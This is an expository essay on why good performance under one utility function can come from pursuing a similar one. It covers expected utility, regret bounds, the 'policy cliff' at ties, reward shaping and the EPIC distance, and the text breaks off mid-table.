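# Why good performance under one utility function may come from pursuing a similar one

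## Utility functions, policies and scores

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers use utility functions to describe what a person, an animal or a machine is trying to bring about. Often they can see the behaviour but not the function, so they pick a candidate, work out how well the behaviour does under it, and take a good result as a sign that the agent is pursuing that function. But behaviour that does well under one utility function usually does well under every similar one, so a good result is consistent with many goals.

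Take a delivery robot. Each trip ends in one of three outcomes, and here are two utility functions over them, U and U′:

| Outcome | U | U′ |
|---|---|---|
| A: the robot hands the parcel to the customer | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| B: the robot leaves the parcel at the door | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| C: the robot fails to deliver | 0 | 0 |

Handing over is slightly better under U, and the door is slightly better under U′. Under both, failure is far worse than either.

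### What the numbers mean

It is not obvious what it means for an outcome to have utility 0.96. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. The standard way to value an uncertain prospect is to calculate its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Suppose that staying dry with free hands has utility 10, staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, and getting wet has utility 0. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it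 has 4.4. A utility function therefore needs some basis for setting the sizes of the gaps.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to determine utilities from choices between gambles, an idea Frank Ramsey had in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam gets utility 0 and Cardiff gets utility 1. The traveller then compares a certain trip to Bangkok with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4.

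The robot's utilities can be read the same way. U(B) = 0.96 means that someone whose preferences fit U would be indifferent between a guaranteed delivery to the door and a gamble with a 96% chance of a hand-over and a 4% chance of no delivery.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method works exactly when preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: any two prospects are comparable.
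- Transitivity: the preferences contain no cycles.
- Continuity: for any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison, in the same proportion, does not reverse it.

Real people violate independence, most famously in the Allais paradox, so the theorem describes an idealised agent. Such an agent has a utility function and ranks all gambles by their expected utility.

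The function is not unique. In the holiday example 0 and 1 were free choices. Starting from 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff would have put Bangkok at 4, and each new number is four times the old one plus one. In general, if U represents someone's preferences, so does aU + b for any positive a and any b, and nothing else does. The reason it makes no difference is one line of algebra. The probabilities p(o) of the outcomes o sum to one, so

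Σ p(o)·(aU(o) + b) = a·Σ p(o)·U(o) + b,

and a positive scale and a constant cannot change which of two sums is larger. The textbook chapter *Preference* compares this with temperature. Twenty degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as ten, since the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, but a rise from 10 to 30 is twice a rise from 10 to 20 on either scale.

Rescaling a utility function does not change the ratio of one utility difference to another. Under U, replacing a hand-over with the door loses 4% of the distance between the best outcome and the worst. Under U′, the opposite replacement loses about 1%. Those percentages are facts about the preferences, unlike the figure 0.96 alone. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a blog post on how to quantify optimisation, concludes that any measure which changes when one rescales or shifts the utilities is suspect. Rescaling also makes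 it hard to say when two functions are "similar". Multiplying U′ by 100 changes its values to 98, 99 and 0, which are far from those of U, but leaves the preferences the same. U and U′ look alike only because both assign 0 to failure and a value at or just below 1 to the best outcome.

### Policies, scores and regret

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each action. For the delivery robot, with one kind of trip and three ways for it to end, a policy comes down to three probabilities. The score of a policy π under a utility function U is its expected utility:

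J_U(π) = Σ P_π(o)·U(o),

where P_π(o) is the probability of outcome o when the agent follows π. The notation has separate places for the policy and the function, and that is deliberate. Anyone can score any policy under any function, whether or not the function had a part in producing the policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on what goes wrong when designers optimise a stand-in for the reward they care about, uses this freedom in its definitions: one policy has a return under the true reward and another return under the proxy.

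Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best attainable score under the same function:

Regret_U(π) = max J_U(π*) − J_U(π),

with the maximum over all available policies π*. A policy with zero regret is optimal for U. Adding a constant to U leaves regret alone, but multiplying U by 100 multiplies regret by 100, so a bare figure for regret means little without the scale. Dividing by the distance between the best and worst attainable scores removes the unit, at a price. If the robot could also set fire to the parcel, at a utility of −99, a regret of 0.04 would shrink from 4% of the range to 0.04% of it, with no change in how the robot behaves.

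### Decisions in many steps

Most agents of interest act more than once, and they are usually modelled with a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action), a reward for each step, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple case, in which the states are the squares of a grid and the task is to reach a goal square. The actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

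The score of a policy under a reward function R is the expected discounted sum

J_R(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ at the second, and so on. Discounting can decide what is best. Suppose that ringing the bell and waiting for the customer takes one step longer than setting the parcel down. With γ = 0.95, a hand-over is worth 0.95 × 1.00 = 0.95 when the robot arrives, and the door is worth 0.96. The preference for handing over has gone, though nobody touched the utilities of the outcomes. (The basic example leaves delay out.)

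This all fits the one-step picture. A policy and an environment together determine a probability for every possible history (a sequence of observations and actions), so choosing a policy is choosing a lottery over histories. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) start from preferences over such lotteries and ask when a reward at each step can express them. The four conditions above give a utility for each whole history, but the step-by-step rewards derived from it may depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, if a third missed delivery in one day is worse than the first, the penalty for a miss can't be fixed for each state unless the state includes the number of misses so far. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition, on how delaying a history by one step affects its value. With it, the utility of a history equals the reward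 for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest.

In the theorem, the reward is unique only up to multiplication by a positive constant. Adding a constant is no longer allowed, which makes sense because it can change how policies rank. If the process never ends, adding c to every reward raises every policy's score by the same c/(1 − γ), so the ranking stays the same. But if a policy can end the process, adding a positive c favours policies that prolong it.

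### Two robots with one score

Robot 1 pursues U′ and always leaves the parcel at the door. Robot 2 pursues U. It hands over the parcel on 96% of its trips and fails to deliver it on the other 4%. This example assumes that a robot with the right policy can achieve any of these outcomes with certainty, so the best attainable score is 1.00 under U and 0.99 under U′.

| | Score under U | Regret under U | Score under U′ | Regret under U′ |
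|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Robot 2 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.9408 | 0.0492 |

Under U, delivery to the door has a utility of 0.96, which means that a certain delivery there is exactly as good as a 96% chance of a hand-over with a 4% chance of failure. Robot 2's policy is that gamble, so it ties with Robot 1. Any policy that acts like Robot 1 on some fraction of trips and like Robot 2 on the rest also scores 0.96, and no other policy does.

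So an evaluator who has U in mind and measures 0.96 can't tell from that score whether the robot is pursuing U imperfectly or U′ perfectly. Scoring under U′ as well would distinguish these two robots, but the evaluator would have to have thought of U′. The difference would also be small, because U and U′ differ by at most 0.03 on any outcome, which limits how much any policy's scores under the two functions can differ.

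Delivery records would distinguish the robots, since one of them never hands anything over, but a score keeps only an average and discards the pattern of outcomes. Even the full pattern can fit more than one utility function. Arghal and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, steer through grids, some of which contained a key. In one set-up there was no door to unlock, so the key was useless. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. One can describe this as slightly clumsy pursuit of the goal square, or as competent pursuit of it with a little weight on keys. In another set-up, two routes were equally short and one of them passed a key, which the model collected in 67.3% of runs. The route with the key is still optimal for the task, so a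 comparison with optimal play does not reveal the habit.

The example assumes that Robot 2's failures are avoidable. If 4% of attempted hand-overs failed whatever the robot did, attempting one would be worth 0.96 under U, the same as the door. Nothing better would be available, so both robots would be optimal for U. Arghal and colleagues note more generally that steady failure may reflect a limit on what a system can do and be no evidence about its goal.

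### Three senses of "pursue"

In the strictest sense, a system pursues a utility function when its policy is optimal for that function. Robot 1's policy is optimal for U′, but Robot 2's is not optimal for U or any sensible alternative, because a policy that mixes hand-overs with failures can be optimal only if the two are equally good and the door is no better. The test is also too easy to pass. Robot 1's policy is optimal for any function that ranks the door highest, including one that ranks a hand-over no higher than losing the parcel. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the limiting case of a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese, where every route, and even aimless wandering, is optimal for getting cheese.

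In a looser sense, a system pursues a utility function if the function predicts its behaviour well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) turns this idea into a formal measure, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do. Robot 2 can pursue U in this sense. If we assume it serves U with occasional accidents, we expect it to hand over the parcel most of the time, and it does. But a robot that chose carelessly under U would often leave the parcel at the door, since that is almost as good as handing it over. Robot 2 never does, so its record looks more like dropped parcels than careless choices.

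The remaining sense concerns an agent's internal workings. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats a goal as a mental state that steers behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching helps. Two machines could both behave as Robot 1 does, one by storing U′ and computing the best action, the other by running a fixed script that ends at the doorstep. Only the first has U′ as a goal in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar point in decision theory, where several critics of the standard arguments for expected utility object that an agent who can be represented as maximising a utility function need not have that function.

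Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, and used them to recover a coarse map of the grid from the model, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map, which is evidence that the model represents where the goal is. The map does not reveal the model's utility function, because it does not show how the model ranks the goal against a key.

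Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that studying a system's behaviour or its internals can distinguish a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a slightly more specific version, such as winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. This worry is weaker for U and U′, which are written out in full, than for a system whose goal has been summed up as "being helpful".

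Most mathematical results on similar utility functions concern optimality and prediction. Both depend only on the policy, the utility function and the environment, so proofs about them don't require knowing how the system works inside. For the same reason, these results can't be used to distinguish the robot that stores U′ from the one that runs the script.

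## Why scores barely change while the best action can change completely

The delivery robot's two utility functions, U and U′, differ by at most 0.03 on any outcome, and a robot that is optimal for U′ has a regret of only 0.04 under U. A short proof shows that the first number limits the second. Let δ be the largest-gap distance between two utility functions, which is the greatest difference between them on any outcome. Then every policy's scores under the two functions differ by at most δ, and a policy that is optimal for one has regret at most 2δ under the other.

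### The proof

Take any policy π. Both of its scores use the same outcome probabilities, so

J_U(π) − J_U′(π) = Σ P_π(o)·(U(o) − U′(o)).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the gaps between the functions. Each gap lies between −δ and δ, so their average does too.

Now let π* be optimal for U and π′ optimal for U′. The regret of π′ under U is J_U(π*) − J_U(π′). Adding and subtracting both policies' scores under U′ splits it into three brackets:

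J_U(π*) − J_U(π′) = [J_U(π*) − J_U′(π*)] + [J_U′(π*) − J_U′(π′)] + [J_U′(π′) − J_U(π′)].

Each outer bracket compares one policy's scores under the two functions, so it is at most δ. The middle bracket is at most zero, because no policy scores higher than π′ under U′. The regret is therefore at most 2δ.

For the delivery robot, π* always hands over the parcel and π′ always leaves it at the door. The three bracketed terms are 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, so the regret is 0.04, which is below the bound of 0.06. Some of that gap is because U and U′ differ by only 0.02 on a hand-over, and the rest is because leaving the parcel at the door is strictly better under U′.

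The limit of 2δ on regret can't, in general, be lowered to a smaller multiple of δ. Suppose there are only two outcomes, worth 0.53 and 0.47 under U and 0.50 each under U′, so δ is 0.03. Every policy is then optimal for U′, including the one that always brings about the second outcome and has a regret of 0.06 under U. The same policy becomes the only optimal one for U′ if the first outcome is worth 0.499 under U′ instead. Its regret is still 0.06, and the limit is 0.062 because δ is now 0.031.

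The same argument applies to policies that are good but not optimal. If π′ has regret r under U′, the middle bracket is at most r, and the regret under U is at most r + 2δ. The proof doesn't depend on the environment. It does require both functions to be on a fixed scale, since rescaling one changes δ. The functions must also be close on every outcome, since functions that are close only on average could still differ greatly on outcomes that an optimiser might seek out.

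### Decisions in many steps

When an agent collects a reward at each step, small gaps add up. Let d be the largest gap between two reward functions on any single step. Over a whole history the two discounted sums differ by at most

d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ).

So the bound holds with δ = d/(1 − γ), and the regret is at most 2d/(1 − γ).

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) proves this without summing the series. Part of the proof compares one policy's values under the two reward functions. Let Δ be the largest difference between those values, over all states and actions. The present step contributes at most d to Δ, and all later steps together contribute at most γΔ. Hence Δ ≤ d + γΔ, which rearranges to Δ ≤ d/(1 − γ). Because Δ covers every state, the bound holds wherever the agent is, not just at the start. *Successor Features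 for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) has the corresponding result for two-player games, where it also applies to any policy, good or bad.

With a gap of 0.001 per step and γ = 0.99, the scores can differ by 0.1 and the regret can reach 0.2. This can happen when the agent's first move commits it to one of two endless loops, where R gives 0.001 per step in one loop and −0.001 in the other, and R′ gives 0 in both.

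How much a loss of 0.2 matters depends on the other rewards. If an agent can earn up to 1 at every step, its best possible total is 100 and a loss of 0.2 hardly matters. If it earns 1 only once, for finishing a job, 0.2 is a fifth of the most it can earn. Small errors in a reward function are therefore more worrying when they recur at every step and the real rewards are rare.

Barreto and colleagues wanted the bound so that an agent could reuse what it had learned on one task when it met a similar one. They suggest keeping a library of policies, spread out so that every task of interest is close to one whose policy has already been worked out. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach twelve target positions and trained on only four. As it learned any one of those four, it got better at all the others, including the eight it never trained on. The agent combined its stored policies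 afresh for each target, so this was not a test of a single fixed policy. It helps skills carry over when one policy serves many similar goals, but this is also why it is hard to infer the goal from the score.

### What a small regret leaves open

Suppose an evaluator accepts any policy whose regret under U is at most ε. By the 2δ bound, every policy that is optimal for some function within ε/2 of U will pass, so the evaluator cannot use a pass to rule out any of those functions.

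Many utility functions can be close enough to U for an agent pursuing them to pass the test. Suppose there are ten outcomes with utilities between 0.96 and 1.00, and the tolerance is 0.05. A function within 0.025 of U can give all ten a utility of about 0.98, with small differences that put them in any order. An agent that perfectly pursues such a function will pass the test for any of the 3,628,800 possible orders, including those where the function's highest-ranked outcome is the one U ranks tenth.

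An agent is guaranteed to pass if its utility function is within ε/2 of U, but it can also pass with a function further away. Robot 1 would pass with a tolerance of 0.04, although U′ is 0.03 away from U and the rule covers only 0.02. The function can even be much further away. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has learned a user's favourite state correctly but has swapped the other two. It behaves perfectly as long as it can reach the favourite, however wrong it is about the rest. The paper also considers an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. All policies then tie under every reward function, so regret is always zero. No distance between reward functions can therefore guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. This means that small regret doesn't show that two functions are close,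 even though a small distance guarantees small regret.

Tightening the tolerance does not fix the test, because Robots 1 and 2 have the same regret under U. Any threshold that rejects the robot with the wrong goal also rejects the clumsy robot with the right goal.

Switching to another performance measure doesn't help if that measure also changes slowly with the utility function. Suppose that moving the utility function U by a distance δ changes a measure M(π, U) by at most Lδ, for some constant L. For the score, L is 1. For regret, L is 2, because the best attainable score and the policy's own score can each move by δ. Any such measure gives a policy nearly the same value under two close utility functions, so it cannot separate them.

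If M instead separates them, giving Robot 1 the value 0 for U and 1 for U′, then the changes in M along a straight line from U to U′ add up to 1. If we divide that line into n equal steps, M changes by at least 1/n on at least one of them. Each step covers a distance of 0.03/n, so on that step M changes at a rate of at least 1/0.03, or about 33 per unit of utility, however short the steps are. M must therefore be steep somewhere between the two functions, and near that place a slight error in writing down the utility function gives a quite different answer.

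One steep measure asks whether the policy is optimal and returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. We can find where it jumps by mixing the two functions, with weight t on U′ and 1 − t on U. A hand-over is then worth 1.00 − 0.02t and the door is worth 0.96 + 0.03t. These are equal at t = 0.8, where Robot 1 goes from failing to passing. To be sure which side of t = 0.8 the intended function is on, an evaluator would have to know the utilities to within a fraction of a percentage point. That precision is hard to achieve when the utilities come from people's judgements about gambles, because few people could say whether a doorstep delivery is as good as a 96% or a 98% chance of a hand-over.

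So there is a trade-off between robustness and discrimination. If small mistakes in the utility function barely affect a measure, it will also give nearly the same result for similar utility functions. A measure sensitive enough to distinguish them will sometimes depend on differences in the third decimal place.

### Why more episodes do not help

An evaluator usually estimates a score by running the policy many times and taking the average. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. If the episodes are independent and each one scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of n episodes is off by x or more is at most 2·exp(−2nx²). Setting this to 5% with x = 0.02 gives

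n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.02²) ≈ 4,600.

Halving the error takes four times as many episodes, about 18,400.

In 4,600 trips, Robot 1 leaves 4,600 parcels at the door and averages exactly 0.96. Robot 2 hands over about 4,416, fails to deliver about 184, and averages very nearly 0.96. Further trips bring the two averages closer together because both robots have the same expected score. Collecting more scores therefore won't help distinguish them.

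The delivery records still separate them, and a single trip is enough, since only Robot 1 leaves parcels at the door.

### Where the best action flips

The mixtures of U and U′ also show how an optimal policy can change completely when the function has hardly moved.

| Share of U′ | Value of a hand-over | Value of the door | Best score | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 1.0000 | Hand over |
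| 0.40 | 0.9920 | 0.9720 | 0.9920 | Hand over |
| 0.79 | 0.9842 | 0.9837 | 0.9842 | Hand over |
| 0.81 | 0.9838 | 0.9843 | 0.9843 | Door |
| 1 | 0.9800 | 0.9900 | 0.9900 | Door |

Between 0.79 and 0.81, the utility of any outcome changes by at most 0.0006 and the best score changes by 0.0001, but the optimal robot goes from handing over every parcel to handing over none. The best score barely changes because it can't change by more than the score that changes most. But when two actions are tied for the best score, even a tiny change in their scores can determine which one is better.

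When one action is clearly best, a small enough change to the utility function leaves it best. If it beats the runner-up by a margin g, it stays best under any function less than g/2 away, because neither action's value can move by as much as g/2. Under U the margin is 0.04, so handing over is best under every function less than 0.02 away from U. Long horizons shrink this range, because a reward gap of d can move each action's value by d/(1 − γ). With the same margin and γ = 0.99, a reward change of 0.0002 per step could be enough to reverse the choice.

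Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) give a simple many-step example in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*. If the reward is c times some quantity x, the agent should make x large when c is positive and small when c is negative, so the whole policy reverses as c passes zero. They expect such jumps to be sparse. In their experience, a small change in the reward usually leads to a small change in the optimal policy, though they did not count the jumps.

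### The Policy Cliff

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that the jump is a general feature of Markov decision processes and argues that it explains several faults in language models. The proof works with optimal action values. Q(s, a) is the score from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. These values move by at most d/(1 − γ) when the reward moves by d, which is a standard result. If the optimal action in every state is unique, and stays unique for all nearby rewards, the optimal policy also varies continuously. At a tie it does not, and Xu shows this by construction:

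1. Start from a reward function R₀ and a state s₀ in which actions a₁ and a₂ are equally good. The policy takes a₁.
2. Leave the rewards alone for the moment and change the values. Raise Q by a small amount ε at the pair (s₀, a₂). The rise may fade out gradually over nearby pairs, but it must be zero for every other action that was tied for best in s₀.
3. Work backwards to the reward function that has these new values. The reward for a step is the value now minus the discounted best value at the next step: R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ·E[max Q(s′, ·)].
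4. Compare it with R₀. The first term has moved by at most ε and the second by at most γε, so the reward has moved by at most (1 + γ)ε.
5. Action a₂ now beats a₁ by ε, and it beats every other action in s₀ as well.

However small ε is, an optimal policy must now take a₂. Working backwards from the values avoids the problem with changing the reward at s₀ directly, which is that the value of every state that leads there would also change, and those changes could in turn affect the tie.

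Choosing at random among tied actions does not prevent a large change in the policy. If m actions tie for best and the policy gives each an equal chance, a small change in reward that favors one of them puts all the probability on that action. This moves (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is half for two actions and 90% for ten.

However, the jump barely lowers performance under R₀. The actions a₁ and a₂ were equally good under R₀, and by the discounted bound, the new policy's regret under R₀ goes to zero as ε does. An evaluator who scores policies with R₀ would not notice the change. It can do serious damage only under another function for which a₁ and a₂ are far from equal.

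For language models, Xu treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, all lines of reasoning that reach the correct answer tie, whether they are sound or invented afterwards, short or long, in the requested format or not. Suppose the designers also care about soundness, length and format but left them out of the reward. Xu proves that the trained policy is suboptimal for the full reward whenever, in some state it reaches, one of the tied actions would do better than the policy does on the missing part.

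Fu and colleagues (2025) found that training Qwen2.5-7B to reason raised its accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 13.6% to 28.4%, but lowered the share of queries on which it met all of the user's constraints from 16.0% to 10.5%. In Xu's account, obeying the constraints was not rewarded, so nothing in the training preserved that behavior. The remedy is a small extra reward to break the tie. Xu's example comes from Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), who trained models to control the length of their reasoning without losing accuracy. They subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for each token by which an answer missed the requested length. This penalty can become large, since an answer that is 1,000 tokens off loses 0.3 and a correct answer receives only 1.

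These cases fit the theory, but most of them also fit a simpler explanation: a system trained on a reward neglects whatever the reward leaves out. This can happen without any discontinuity. Showing a discontinuity requires changing the reward by an amount known to be small and observing a large change in behaviour.

Xu tried something close to this with a large model that handles both text and images, trained on separate rewards for safety, human values and general quality. Slightly modifying the safety reward led to large differences on safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. But Xu does not state the largest gap between the original and modified rewards, so the result cannot be checked against the theorem. Xu also compares individual trained models, and acknowledges that noise in training makes runs differ, though two training frameworks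 gave comparable results. Xu concedes that the theory lacks systematic empirical tests. The theory also describes optimal policies, which training only approaches.

Xu does prove that there is a way to smooth the cliff. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus to the objective for randomness in the choice of action, with a weight α. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), so that near ties lead to nearly equal probabilities. When the reward changes by d, the share of probability that moves in any state is at most d/(2α(1 − γ)). The delivery robot has one step, so its limit is δ/(2α):

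| Weight α | Hand-overs, regularised for U | Hand-overs, regularised for U′ | Probability that moves | Limit | Regret under U of the policy for U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% | None | 0 |
| 0.01 | 98.2% | 26.9% | 71% | 150% | 0.0007 |
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 47.5% | 12% | 15% | 0.016 |

With a weight of 0.1, the policies for U and U′ are similar, but the robot that should prefer handing parcels over leaves 40% of them at the door. With a weight of 0.01, it behaves almost perfectly, but the limit on how much probability can move is at least 100%, so it rules nothing out. Long horizons make this worse. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, a reward change of 0.0002 is enough to bring the limit to 100%. The policy is continuous, as the theorem requires, but the theorem still allows it to change extremely sharply when the reward changes slightly. A policy that changes more gradually is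 also less decisive, as Xu points out.

### How common near ties are

Exact ties are common when the reward depends only on whether an answer is right. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains how they affect GRPO, a method for training language models in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from how far each answer's reward is above or below the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model has no difference to learn from. *Prompt replay* (2026) reports that training wastes a lot of computing on such questions. Wrong answers are failures anyway, so only the ties among right answers bear on which policy is optimal. Those answers may differ in length, clarity or soundness and still earn the same reward.

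Near ties are harder to count, because that requires knowing the value of each action. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues studied agents that learn to play Atari games by estimating the value of every action and taking the action with the highest estimate. In a typical run, one learning update changed the highest-valued action in about 10% of states. When the researchers asked more than 50 specialists how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000.

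Late in training, when the scores had stopped improving, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states at each update. In the game Pong, the agent was arguably already optimal. One would expect this if many actions had nearly equal value, and a training method that widens the gaps between action values substantially reduced the changes. But near ties are only part of the explanation. Most of the switches were not between actions with the same effect, and replacing the deep network with a linear one sharply reduced the changes. Schaul and colleagues think that noisy updates to deep networks are the most likely cause. The agents' estimates changed in these experiments while the reward function stayed the same, so these rates of change are not estimates of how often a slightly different goal would change the best action.

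Language models make near ties easier to see. In greedy decoding, the model scores every possible next token and chooses the one with the highest score. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, which round differently. The g/2 rule applies here with token scores in place of utilities, so the chosen token cannot change if the largest difference in score from rounding is less than half the gap between the top two tokens.

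The top two tokens were within 0.001 of each other at only 0.7% to 1.4% of steps, but that is still about two to four near ties in an answer of 256 tokens, and one changed token can alter everything after it. Across the models Du and colleagues tested, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats. With the smallest model, 59 of 100 mathematics prompts diverged. In 30 of those, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the step they measured. In the other 29, the gap was 0.001 or more, and they attribute the change to rounding errors that had built up earlier. Higher precision prevents most of this divergence. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared one model's answers across different computing set-ups and found that over 90% diverged in BF16, against 2.2% in a 32-bit format.

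These figures show that near ties that are rare at each step can become common over a whole answer, and that an average reveals little of this. They don't measure how often goals tie, because a token's score is not the utility of an outcome. Du and colleagues gave 100 school mathematics problems to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters. It solved 27 in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but nine of these were solved only in BF16 and ten only in FP16. A more accurate model of similar size solved 66% and changed between right and wrong on only 2% of the problems.

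## What it means for two utility functions to be close

The limit of 2δ on regret is useful only for utility functions on a fixed scale. Without a fixed scale, the largest-gap distance doesn't reliably show how similar two goals are. For example, if U is the delivery robot's utility function, 0.001U and −0.001U differ by at most 0.002 on any outcome, but the first ranks a hand-over highest and the second ranks failure highest. U and 100U express the same preferences but are 99 apart.

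Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make this point in general form in *STARC*. Unless all policies tie under R, εR and −εR rank policies in opposite orders for every positive ε, yet shrinking ε brings the two functions arbitrarily close together. The 2δ bound still holds for such pairs, but it rules out no policy. With δ = 0.002, it limits regret to 0.004, but the best and worst scores under 0.001U are only 0.001 apart, so every policy meets the limit.

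A better distance would be zero for two reward functions that rank all policies the same way, and would otherwise grow with the loss that optimising one instead of the other could cause. Defining it first requires knowing which changes to a reward function don't change how it ranks policies.

### Changes that leave the ranking alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one such change. Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, is less obvious. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace R by

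R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. The agent collects the discounted potential of each state it enters and pays the potential of each state it leaves. Over a whole history these payments cancel. Entering s₁ at the first step adds γΦ(s₁), and leaving it at the second step subtracts γΦ(s₁). Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no policy can change the state it starts in.

Suppose the robot drives from a depot to a garden gate and from there to the customer. A delivery earns 1, nothing else earns anything, and γ is 0.9. Give the gate a potential of 0.5 and everywhere else 0:

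| Step | R | Shaped R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the depot | 0 | 0 |
| Depot to gate | 0 | 0.45 |
| Gate back to depot | 0 | −0.5 |
| Gate to customer (delivery) | 1 | 0.5 |

Driving straight to the customer scores 0.9 under both functions. Turning back once at the gate and then delivering scores 0.729 under both. The two functions' rewards for a single step differ by as much as 0.5, so the bound d/(1 − γ) would allow their scores for the same route to differ by up to 5, but here the scores are equal.

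The penalty for leaving the gate is essential. If the designer only added a bonus of 0.45 for each arrival at the gate from the depot, a robot would earn more by driving back and forth forever (0.45/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.37) than by delivering straight away (1.35).

A score depends only on expected rewards, so shifting reward between an action's possible results also leaves it unchanged if the action's expected reward stays the same. Suppose the customer is at home half the time, and ringing the bell earns 1 if someone answers and 0 if nobody does. A reward of 0.5 for every ring would give the same scores. Skalse and colleagues call this redistribution over successor states. It also covers steps that cannot happen, whose rewards can be anything because they have probability zero.

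Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions give the same policy ordering in an environment exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. Adding a constant c to every reward in an endless process counts as shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) everywhere. Redistribution, unlike shaping, depends on the environment's probabilities. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the 1999 result that if a change to the rewards preserves the optimal policies in every environment, it must be potential shaping, apart from a positive scale and a constant.

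Any neighbourhood of a utility function, measured by raw distance, contains other functions that assign different values but rank policies the same way. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this by adding a small enough multiple of a shaping term to the original reward. The shaping term shifts every policy's score by the same amount, so scoring more policies cannot reveal a difference that matters.

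Training on equivalent rewards can still produce different agents. The argument that shaping makes no difference to a learner applies to rules that ignore a constant added to the estimated value of every action in a state, such as "take the action with the highest estimated value". *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against extending the argument to arbitrary learning rules or to neural networks.

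### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores shaping and scale. It is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and its first step puts each reward function into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and A is a random action. If R contains a shaping term, −Φ(s) appears in the first term and +Φ(s) in the third, so they cancel. Φ(s′) cancels between the first two terms in the same way, and the last term removes the remaining averages. So R and every shaped version of it have the same standard form.

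The second step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen "coverage distribution" of transitions, and convert it to the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated functions, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. Multiplying either reward function by a positive number does not change ρ, so it does not change the distance.

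For a single choice among the robot's three outcomes, the standard form is just the utility minus its average. With equal weight on each outcome, the distances are:

| Pair | Largest gap | EPIC distance | Policy orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
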